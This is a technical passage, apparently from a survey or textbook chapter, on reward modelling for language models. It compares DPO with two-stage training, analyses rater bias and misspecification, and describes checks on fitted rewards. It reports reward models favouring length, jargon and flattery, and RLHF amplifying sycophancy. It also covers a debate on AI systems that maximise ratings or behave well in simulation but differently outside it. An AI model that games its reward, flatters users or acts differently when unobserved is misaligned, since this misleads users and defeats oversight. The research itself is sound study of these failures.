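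For two responses, let x be the difference in how fast their log-probabilities change with a parameter, and let d be the difference in their target rewards. At the first small training step, the DPO gradient sums x(σ(d) − ½) over pairs, weighted by how often each pair was compared. The gradient of the expected target reward sums xd, weighted by the product of the two responses' starting probabilities. For small d, σ(d) − ½ is about d/4, so the two gradients point in about the same direction if the compared responses were sampled from the starting policy. This isn't guaranteed when developers reuse comparisons of another model's responses, though importance weighting can help.

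### Auxiliary variables

During training, AuxDPO adds an offset to each response's implicit reward to represent the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. It discards the offsets afterwards. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the comparisons and leave the policy unchanged, so the method allows only offsets that would not have changed the policy's first step in two-stage training. Formally, the offset times the gradient of the log-probability must average to zero over the starting policy's responses.

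In the example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so responses 1 and 2 must have equal offsets. The combined reward is then

(s, −s, 0) + (a, a, 0),

which equals the target (1, 2, 0) when s = −0.5 and a = 1.5. Because every pair now fits exactly, the counts no longer matter, and θ is −0.50 in both runs.

Two-stage training would go twice as far, to −1.0. AuxDPO's guarantee relies on a linear approximation around the starting policy, which becomes accurate as the KL penalty grows and the policy moves less. At τ = 1, the approximation gives the correct direction but the wrong distance.

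For language models, Gopalan and colleagues used two offsets per comparison and replaced the exact restriction with a penalty. They tested three models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen or correct response the higher log-probability. They either trained on 80% of each benchmark and tested on the rest, or trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested on the benchmarks. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the starting policy, with DPO before the arrow and AuxDPO after it.

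| Model | MMLU-Pro, same source | MMLU-Pro, from UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, same source | RewardBench 2, from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 → 63.3 | 8.2 → 14.3 | 56.0 → 66.7 | 14.3 → 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 → 45.8 | 6.3 → 12.5 | 77.2 → 86.4 | 14.1 → 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 → 61.8 | 11.3 → 22.2 | 55.1 → 65.3 | −8.2 → 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve settings. IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss, beat AuxDPO in one of them, scoring 14.6 with the 1-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro and got 25.4% right before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it got 46.6% right with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

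AuxDPO's gains are large, but it is less clear that they come from correcting misspecification. The best evidence that they do comes from runs in which the researchers trained only the last block of the network, or only small adapter matrices inside it. The policy class is most limited in these runs, and AuxDPO had a clear advantage in them.

Full fine-tuning is harder to explain this way. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses, and the log-probability gradients of the training responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, small parameter changes can produce any implicit rewards on those responses, and only zero offsets satisfy the restriction exactly. The implementation includes a term that stops the offsets from vanishing. The offsets may therefore help by regularising the fit. The language-model experiments compare AuxDPO only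 with DPO and two DPO variants, so they don't show whether it matches two-stage training.

### When the reward model is limited too

Two-stage training reaches an expected reward of 1.42 in the three-response example because it starts from the correct rewards. Gopalan and colleagues state this assumption when they say that two-stage training would have raised the expected reward for any policy class. A real reward model has its own restricted optimum, which may differ from the correct rewards.

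If the reward model, like the policy's implicit reward, can only multiply the values 1, −1 and 0 by a slope, then with counts of 5, 5 and 50 it converges to a slope of 0.40. The second stage finds the best policy for that reward, which at τ = 1 is θ = 0.40, so the expected reward falls to 0.90, as it did with DPO. The same projection causes the error, but now in the first stage, and perfect policy optimisation in the second stage doesn't correct it.

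A limited reward model does not always fail in this way. If its only feature indicates whether a response is response 2, it must score responses 1 and 3 equally, so it cannot represent the target either. Fitted to the same counts, it scores response 2 1.42 higher than the other two, and the second stage reaches θ = −0.93 and an expected reward of 1.39. Each reward model has a single weight, so the choice of feature matters more here than the size of the class.

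Shi and colleagues work through each combination. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its average target reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. One of their constructions illustrates all four cases. Two good responses have a target reward of 12 each and a bad one has a target reward of 0. All three start out equally likely, raters compare every pair equally often, and τ = 1. A limited reward model must score the bad response halfway between the good ones. A limited policy must put the bad response's log-probability halfway between those of the good ones, which can differ by at most 4. The starting policy has a value of 8.

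| Reward class | Policy class | Better method in general | Two-stage value here | DPO value here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Adequate | Limited | Two-stage, or equal | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Limited | Adequate | DPO, or equal | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Limited | Limited | Depends on the classes | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When only the policy is limited, two-stage training learns the correct rewards and then searches the policy class for the policy with the highest value. That policy can make the bad response less likely by concentrating on one of the good ones, which gives the good responses probabilities of 87% and 2% and the bad response 12%. DPO cannot reach this solution because its loss requires the implicit reward to predict the raters' even split between the good responses. The implicit reward therefore scores the good responses equally, which forces the bad response to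 have the same score. As a result, DPO leaves the policy at its starting point, whatever the size of the reward or the strength of the penalty.

Drawing fresh comparisons from the current policy does not fix this. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO returns to the starting policy even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that compares lopsided pairs more often to offset the flattening of the sigmoid.

When only the reward model is limited, two-stage training is at a disadvantage by the same argument. The even split between the good responses forces all three scores to be equal, and training on a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged. DPO doesn't use the limited class of reward models, so it reaches the ideal policy.

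If the policy and reward model are both limited and the reward class contains exactly the policy's implicit rewards, both methods fit the same function and return the same policy. Fresh comparisons can then give DPO an advantage. Shi and colleagues change the three rewards to 24, 12 and 0 but keep the limits. Ordinary DPO converges to a policy with a value of 15.6, where the log-probabilities of the two better responses differ by about 1.5, because comparisons between the second-best and worst responses counteract the others. With fresh comparisons, those pairs become rare as the policy concentrates on the best response, and the policy reaches its limit of 4 and a value of 20.3. Fresh comparisons do not always help, since they made the policy swing towards the worst response in the earlier example with one feature.

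If the reward and policy classes are limited in different ways, either two-stage training or DPO can win, though the examples are contrived. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks one good response above the other. This breaks the tie, and two-stage training scores 0.73 against DPO's 0.67. In another, the reward class is richer than the policy class, but the fitted reward exaggerates the differences and the second stage overshoots. DPO wins there by only about five millionths, so the example shows little more than that DPO can win.

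### Why a policy can need more data than a reward model

These cases treat adequacy as given, but Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probability for the first token must already reflect what may follow. In the ideal policy, that probability is proportional to

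π₀(first token) × average of exp(r(response)/τ) over the starting policy's continuations.

Training makes a first token more likely if the starting policy usually follows it with high-reward text, even if the token itself adds nothing to the reward. The policy therefore has to learn a function that depends on both the reward and how the starting policy tends to continue the text. This function can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

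Shi and colleagues derive a sample-size result from this for two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, an estimator that limits the number of non-zero weights can achieve an average squared error in the reward model's reward differences of order k ln d / n. Any estimator of the DPO policy has an error of at least order d/n, because the continuations spread the dependence over all the features. Both classes contain their targets, so the gap comes entirely from limited data.

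The gap may be modest at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model on frozen features used between 4.2% and 7.5% of them. With 4,096 features and 5% in use, k ln d is about 1,700, so the advantage is a factor of 2.4, ignoring the unknown constants.

The proof also covers less than the summary suggests. The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d², which is about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. Limiting the number of non-zero weights is computationally hard, and the efficient alternative has a guarantee of order √(k ln d / n), which is weaker than d/n at those sample sizes. The proved advantage therefore applies only to the estimator that is hard to compute. Training a reward model with the plain log loss does not enforce sparse weights.

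Asking raters how much better one response is, not just which they prefer, can also reduce the data needed. The standard guarantee for DPO that Viano and colleagues cite requires a number of comparisons that grows like e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. They prove that accurate ratings can remove this exponential growth. One of their methods adds a squared error between the rated difference and the implicit reward difference to the DPO loss. However, even perfect ratings do not overcome a policy's limited capacity. In the three-response example with counts of 5, 5 and 50, least squares on such ratings also gives a slope of 0.40.

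### Experiments with language models

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing harmlessness model as the target reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and a linear head. They compared two-stage training with the version of DPO that draws fresh comparisons, using three random seeds.

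The results matched the theory. Two-stage training did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. DPO also did better when both were limited, which the researchers attribute to a particularly weak reward model. When neither was limited, two-stage training gained a clear advantage as the researchers scaled up the rewards. They had predicted this because the DPO gradient differs more from the gradient of the true objective when reward differences are large.

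The test favors two-stage training in one respect. In the runs with an adequate reward model, the policy trained directly on the harmlessness model that defined the target, so the reward had no error. Developers never have such a reward model. The runs show what happens when the first stage is perfect, but not how good it must be for two-stage training to do better.

A separate experiment measured the first stage alone. The researchers trained the same starting model either as a reward model or with DPO, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and judged how well each learned the preferences. The reward model did better than DPO as the data became scarcer, for both general quality and safety. This agrees with the direction of the sample-size result, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

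Older results are harder to fit into the four cases because real policy optimisation is not exact. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the target reward. DPO achieved more reward at every KL divergence than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in the second stage. Shi and colleagues cite this as a case of DPO beating two-stage training with a weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO when PPO received the classifier's true scores. Exact optimisation of an accurate reward can never do worse than DPO with the same policy class, so at least part of PPO's deficit must have come from the optimiser. A better reward model would not have removed that part.

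## Telling human judgement from human error in the fit

A reward model that fits its raters perfectly also fits their mistakes, as in the toy case where hurried raters overlooked a factual error in a medical answer.

A developer might want a reward model to capture what raters choose, what they would choose on reflection, or what is good for the people who read the responses. The raters in the medical case would have noticed the error and marked that answer down if they'd had ten more minutes. But if careful raters shared a false belief about a drug, the answer they preferred on reflection could still harm a patient.

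Comparison data record only the raters' choices. Economists who study revealed preference infer what people want from what they choose, assuming that they choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as a rough approximation, but point out that someone who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. They also consider philosophers' proposals underdefined and disputed, including reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and particular judgements until the two agree.

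### The argument from systematic error

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth debate an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons why powerful AI could be lethal. Yudkowsky argues that raters make regular, predictable errors, so the function that best predicts their ratings must predict the errors too. A system that learns this function faithfully has learned a false description of what people want. He concludes that perfectly maximising the ratings would kill the raters.

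Minimizing the log loss fits the reward to how often raters choose each answer, so predictable errors in their choices can make the reward wrong. Suppose an honest answer has a target reward 1 higher than a flattering one, so that careful raters choose it 73% of the time. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, the honest answer still wins 68% of comparisons and still gets the higher fitted reward. But if flattery instead makes an answer seem better by 2, the flattering answer wins 73% of the time and its fitted reward is 1 higher. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that lead more precise but doesn't correct the error.

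Checking that raters agree does not solve this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors. If all of them are tired, selecting the annotations that agree most will preserve their shared mistakes.

To conclude that a wrong reward leads to catastrophe, one must also assume that some system pursues high ratings very effectively. Wentworth stresses that Yudkowsky's point is conditional on this assumption and does not show that training would produce such a system.

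### Does a slightly wrong reward matter?

Tyre accepts that ratings contain systematic errors but asks why this should be lethal, since a reward that is slightly wrong in some places should lose only some value there. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data are nearly right, when ratings are often very far from what people want. For example, queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterwards is a poor measure of how the day felt.

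Wentworth claims that, in general, an approximate reward is harmless if it is accurate everywhere. Indeed, if every score is within 0.1 of the target reward, the response with the highest score is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Wentworth allows larger errors in some cases where both rewards are very low. But training on comparisons does not guarantee accuracy everywhere, because the loss is an average. An excess loss of 5 on one comparison in a thousand adds only 0.005 to the average.

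One of Tyre's objections is to Wentworth's view that the danger lies in generalisation and not in approximation. At 20, Tyre tried to maximise the number of pages read per day and drifted towards lighter books. This happened because the measure was imperfect, not because light books were an exotic new situation. The objection is fair to raise against Wentworth's wording, but it does not refute the claim about accuracy, since page count was always a poor measure of the value of light books.

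Tyre also doubts that "everywhere" can be literally true, because some situations are too unlikely to matter. But Tyre concedes that a powerful AI would create situations nobody can predict, so in practice the requirement comes close to accuracy everywhere.

A third objection is that a system given enough examples, such as a trillion examples of happy people, might learn a concept of happiness that is vague only in ways that don't matter. Wentworth expects a system to learn such a concept even without labels, but doubts that training on ratings would make the system pursue it. Wherever ratings and happiness differ in training, a system that pursues ratings earns more reward than one that pursues happiness.

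Tyre answers that raters would strongly penalise extreme strategies, such as forcing people to press the approval button. A system might also learn a simple rule against hurting people before it could model the rating process. Wentworth responds that a system with a detailed model of its training could behave well in simulations but differently outside them. Tyre finds this plausible but remains wary of predictions about how very capable systems will reason.

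Much of this dispute concerns the motives of an AI that plans, and a reward model does not plan. For a reward model, the question is whether training favours the rule that predicts ratings or a simpler rule closer to what the raters wanted. With unlimited capacity and data, training favours the rule that predicts ratings. Tyre's remark about simple rules suggests that a limited model might come closer to what the raters wanted.

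### Errors that a limited model drops

Suppose raters judge quality correctly except for how they respond to confidence. On unfamiliar topics, they score a confident answer too high by b compared with a hedged one. On familiar topics, they find the confident answer arrogant and score it too low by b. The reward model receives an accurate measure of quality and a feature for confidence, but it must give confidence the same weight on every topic. Quality and confidence are unrelated in the data.

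If the two kinds of topic are equally common, the errors cancel and the least-squares weight on confidence is zero. The limited model then tracks quality better than the raters do, and better than a larger model that reproduces their error on each topic. But if 75% of comparisons concern unfamiliar topics, the weight is 0.75b − 0.25b = 0.5b, and the model rewards confidence even on familiar topics, where the raters are biased against it.

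A developer therefore can't rely on a capacity limit to remove raters' errors. The limit helps only when the error is too complicated for the model class and its effects happen to cancel in the data. Yudkowsky describes raters' errors as having short descriptions, and a reward model would need only one weight to represent a general liking for long or flattering answers.

### Judgement that ends up on a crude cue

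Limited capacity can also produce a bias that no rater has. Let q be the quality of a response and l its length, both standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Raters value only quality and their ratings equal q. The model sees only length and predicts wl. Its average squared error is

average of (q − wl)² = 1 − 2 × 0.5w + w² = 1 − w + w²,

which is lowest at w = 0.5. Longer responses receive higher scores although no rater values length. If the model instead learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons and both variables are normally distributed, the log loss gives a weight of about 0.39.

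Each weight is the best available on these data, where longer responses really are better on average. The fit fails when someone lengthens a response without improving it. Padding a response by two standard deviations raises its least-squares reward by 1 but doesn't change the raters' judgement. The log-loss model predicts that the padded version will beat the original 69% of the time, but raters who value only quality would split evenly.

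Giving the model a measure of quality reduces its weight on length, but only an exact measure removes that weight entirely. In the table, the added measure equals q plus independent noise of variance 1.

| What the model sees | Weight on the quality measure | Weight on length | Variation in ratings explained | Reward gained by padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.50 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Length and the noisy measure | 0.43 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.57 |
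| The noisy measure | 0.50 | – | 50% | 0 |
| Length and exact quality | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The second model predicts ratings better than the third, so a developer who selects for fit will choose the one that rewards padding. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same structure. A hidden variable raised both quality and length, but preferences depended only on quality. Least squares still gave length a weight of about 0.53, because the model had only a noisy proxy for quality.

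Removing the cue can shift some of its weight to another cue. Suppose the model's inputs are length and confidence, and every pair among length, confidence and quality has a correlation of 0.5. Both inputs get a weight of 1/3. If the developer deletes length and refits, the weight on confidence rises to 0.5.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a similar shift during policy training, without refitting the reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. Responses became shorter as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

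Adding ties to the training data is another remedy. If half the comparisons are ties between responses of equal quality, with length differences as large as in the other half, the least-squares weight on length in the length-only model falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Developers who leave ties out lose this evidence. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties that should most reduce reliance on cues such as length.

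Some of the weight a reward model puts on length may still reflect real human judgement. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones. Its method targets length bias, but the paper leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. In *Patterning in Practice*, reweighting the training data by length alone improved accuracy on a benchmark's hard pairs, but it reduced accuracy on easy pairs and on other data more than the paper's own method did.

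### Length, style and flattery in fitted reward models

A reward model can favour a feature because raters favour it or because it stands in for something else they value. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) groups failures into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation. A measured preference for length could belong to any of these groups. Researchers can narrow down the cause by showing people and reward models the same pairs of responses, in which only one feature differs.

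Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public data.

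The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. In a sample of the training data, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it, but people chose jargon less often in the rewritten pairs. This would be expected if jargon often accompanied something raters valued and the reward models learned to reward jargon itself, as with length in the worked example.

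List formatting shows a different pattern. In training pairs where only one response had a list, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. In the test, reward models scored the list higher about as often as people chose it, and their rankings differed from the majority's on only 12.6% of pairs. The models therefore seem to have learned a real human preference, though the data can't show whether people would still have that preference on reflection.

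People chose the flattering answer in about half of the flattery pairs, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Although these rates are similar, the models were poor at predicting which flattering answers people would prefer. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for a coin flip.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models with extra pairs in which the losing response had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because it fell for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The extra pairs always taught the model to penalize the feature, even when people liked it. But with only 100 pairs per feature, changes of four or five percentage points could be due to chance.

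Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used questions with known answers, so they could identify errors without asking raters. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and with a padded correct one (477 words). An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, preferred the correct answer about half the time when it was short, but favoured it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

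The researchers also tested what happens when a user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |

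The two Qwen3 models share a training procedure, and the larger one did better in both columns. In this comparison, extra capacity reduced the error instead of reproducing it more faithfully. But this is only one pair of models, and they faced different questions because the researchers filtered the questions by what each model could answer.

All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with such an expression, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

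Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases after training. For length, they found the direction in the model's last internal state that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. In the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across all five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. Agreement is useful evidence when the user is right, so judgement and error are hard to separate along one direction.

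This kind of error can spread to the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that, on prompts containing a false belief, mild optimisation makes the policy agree with the user more often if the starting policy's agreeing responses have a higher average reward than its corrections. The effect is small when the starting policy almost never agrees.

Test sets can introduce biases of their own. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Because people actually made these choices, the set is more realistic than one built from rewritten answers. But a reward model that always preferred the shorter response would score 100%, so the set can reveal a bias toward longer responses but not the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

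### Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from errors

In the example with honest and flattering answers, the flattering one won 73% of the time. Raters might value the honest answer more by 1 but overrate the flattering one by 2. They might value the flattering answer more by 1 and judge both answers correctly. Or they might value the honest answer more by 1 but choose as if their values were reversed. All three explanations predict the same comparisons, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them.

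Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in a general form. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

The simplest explanation of human behaviour is not necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as a reward of zero combined with a planner that ignores the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. A reasonable explanation is probably longer because it must specify details of human bias, such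 as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

Although program length is not the same as the number of weights in a reward model, the result undermines the hope that a preference for simple functions will by itself select judgement over error. The developer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. Fein and colleagues made one when they assumed that padding should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. That assumption is uncontroversial for school mathematics, but a similar one about political advice or fiction would be harder to defend.

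People make such judgements about one another, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of these would let a machine infer the rest from data.

### How much a wrong model of the rater costs

Any such assumption can be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how such errors affect the reward an algorithm infers from a person's sequence of actions. Their measure of the distance between two rewards ignores scale and is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order.

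One common mistake, assuming the wrong temperature, is harmless by that measure. Many algorithms assume that people choose better actions with higher probability, and the temperature sets how random their choices are. A wrong temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Likewise, if a single Bradley–Terry rater's choices follow σ(d/2) when the true reward difference is d, the fit recovers d/2 and ranks every response correctly. But the scale still affects a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty.

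Other mistakes can have severe effects. If the algorithm assumes a discount rate, which measures how much less a person values later rewards, that is wrong by even a tiny amount, then for some true rewards the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the usual models of noisy choice, can guarantee that a small error in predicted behaviour means a small error in the inferred reward.

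Raters who compare finished responses don't have to discount anything, so the result about discounting doesn't transfer directly. But comparisons are similarly sensitive to small errors when raters are nearly indifferent. If A truly beats B 50.1% of the time and a small bias reduces this to 49.9%, the fitted reward difference changes from 0.004 to −0.004. The absolute error is tiny, but the ranking reverses, and the two rewards are opposites under a distance that ignores scale. These are worst-case results, and clear preferences with large reward differences are much less fragile.

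### Modelling what raters believe

Some errors arise because raters misunderstand what they see. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it appeared to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgement of what the raters believed had happened. If they thought the hand was grasping the ball, their approval shows that they value grasping.

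In their model, the evaluator gives each feature of the AI's behaviour a fixed value, and the feedback is

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × its value).

The true return uses the actual strengths in place of the believed ones. If the developer knows both sets of strengths, the feedback gives a system of linear equations for the values. The feedback determines the true return if each possible behaviour's actual strengths are a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the examples.

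In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one block and sees none in the others. The feedback then doesn't depend on how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so even a reward that favours them fits it perfectly. If we add a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, the feedback determines the values of all four features, even though the evaluator still misjudges the first block.

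Suppose the evaluator values validity at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. Both blocks are valid, contain a vulnerability, and have otherwise identical features. The evaluator misses the vulnerability in one block and scores it 2, but notices it in the other and scores that block −3. An ordinary least-squares fit to the actual features must give both blocks the same score, −0.5, which puts the value of the vulnerability at −2.5. The belief model recovers −5 and scores both blocks at −3.

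This improvement depends on knowing what the evaluator noticed. If the developer wrongly assumes that the evaluator only half noticed the second vulnerability, the inferred value doubles to −10. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader belief model also works if it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true one can, and if the feedback still determines the return. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test this.

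A belief model is a normative assumption because it treats an evaluator's false beliefs about a response as errors and their values as correct. It can move the target from what evaluators choose towards what they would choose if they understood the response. But if an evaluator notices a vulnerability in the code and doesn't mind it, the model assigns the vulnerability a value of zero, however much it harms the people who use the code.

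## Testing a fitted reward before a policy is trained on it

A developer can find many faults in a fitted reward with only held-out comparisons and a few extra judgements. The order of these checks matters because a result is easier to interpret once earlier checks have ruled out other explanations.

### How low the loss can go

A held-out loss means little until the developer knows the floor, which is the average entropy of the raters' choices. To estimate it, several people must judge the same pairs. If every pair splits 75 to 25, the floor is

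−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562 nats

Suppose that raters choose the more popular response 75% of the time on every comparison. Then the lowest expected log loss a reward model can reach is 0.562 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and no reward model can agree with individual raters more than 75% of the time. A held-out loss of 0.60 is 0.038 above that minimum, so by Pinsker's inequality, the root-mean-square error in the predicted win probabilities is at most 0.14.

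A perfect reward can look mediocre if the developer ignores this ceiling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the target and drew noisy choices from it with the Bradley–Terry model. Of the 300,000 choices, 33.6% went against the target's ranking, so the target itself would have had an accuracy of only 66.4% on them.

With few labels per pair, the entropy of the observed splits underestimates the floor. If five raters judge each 75/25 pair, they often agree by chance, so the entropy averages only 0.442. The developer would then attribute 0.158 of the loss to the model instead of 0.038. A standard correction adds 1/(2n), where n is the number of labels per pair, which raises the estimate to 0.542.

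Even two labels per pair narrow the range for the log-loss floor. If two raters disagree on a share D of pairs, the floor is at least 2D ln 2. It equals that bound when some pairs are unanimous and the rest are even splits, and it is highest when all pairs are equally hard. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about 27% of the time, which puts the floor between 0.37 and 0.44 and the accuracy ceiling between 73% and 84%. The floor for squared error in the predicted probability is exactly D/2, so two labels per pair are enough to estimate it without bias.

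### Looking for the cause of the excess loss

The next check is calibration. The developer groups held-out comparisons by predicted win probability and checks whether responses with a predicted 80% chance win about 80% of the time. If the predictions are too extreme throughout, multiplying all the scores by one constant may be enough to correct them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their fitted scores this way, using a validation set of win probabilities, because their training labels always marked the response with the higher target reward as the winner, however small the difference.

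Large errors can cancel within a group. In the three-response example with feature values 0, 1 and 3, all the predictions fall between 50% and 55%. On average, the model predicts that the higher-scored response wins 53% of the time, and that response actually wins 58% of the time. The gap looks tolerable even though the group includes the badly wrong prediction for b and c. The developer should therefore also group comparisons by topic, length difference or the source of the responses. For a linear head, the best groupings use something other than the model's own features, because fitting already makes the errors average to zero along each feature.

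The developer can then refit the model with more weight on some comparisons. If the class contains the target, the reward should change only by sampling error, but a misspecified fit can change much more. In the three-response example with 3,000 comparisons, the slope has a standard error of about 0.02, but doubling the weight on the pair (b, c) changes the slope from 0.058 to −0.177. For a large model, the developer can estimate the sampling error by refitting on random resamples of the data. A stable reward is weaker evidence that the class contains the target if the model can order every training comparison correctly, because reweighting then has little effect once training has run long enough.

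A reward may move because its class is too small or because no scalar reward fits the preferences. Training a larger model helps distinguish the two. If it lowers the held-out loss from 0.60 to 0.57, limited capacity probably explained most of the 0.038, though better pretraining may have contributed. If the loss stays at 0.60, the developer can train a judge that reads both responses together without having to score each separately. A lower loss from that judge would suggest that the restriction to scalar scores is causing the misfit. For a small, fixed set of responses, the slack programs of Nasipuri and colleagues locate the misfit directly.

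### Checking the clearest preferences separately

Reversing a unanimous preference between similar responses barely changes the average loss. If, on 1% of pairs, the unanimous favourite's reward is 0.1 lower than the other response's instead of 0.1 higher, the average loss rises by only 0.001. The developer therefore has to count such reversals separately.

A second panel should judge the apparently unanimous pairs again, because five raters will all agree by chance on 24% of pairs where raters overall split 75 to 25. If the reward orders 300 confirmed pairs without error, its true reversal rate on such pairs is probably below 1%. If it reverses some, refitting with more weight on the confirmed pairs shows whether the model class can order them correctly and how much accuracy is lost on other pairs.

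### Testing the responses that optimisation selects

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, but a policy in training moves towards responses with high scores. The developer should therefore train a trial policy, have people compare its responses, and repeat the loss and calibration checks on those comparisons.

Best-of-n sampling gives an early warning with no policy training. The developer draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection has a KL divergence from the starting policy of

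ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If the reward model predicts that the selected responses will beat ordinary ones 90% of the time and people prefer them only 60% of the time, optimisation is already exploiting errors. Some faults would be obvious from a handful of selected responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

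Best-of-n sampling rarely produces responses much less common than one in n, but a policy can learn to produce them with enough training. A reward model can therefore pass a best-of-n test and still reward the policy for bad responses.

### Low average error and high regret

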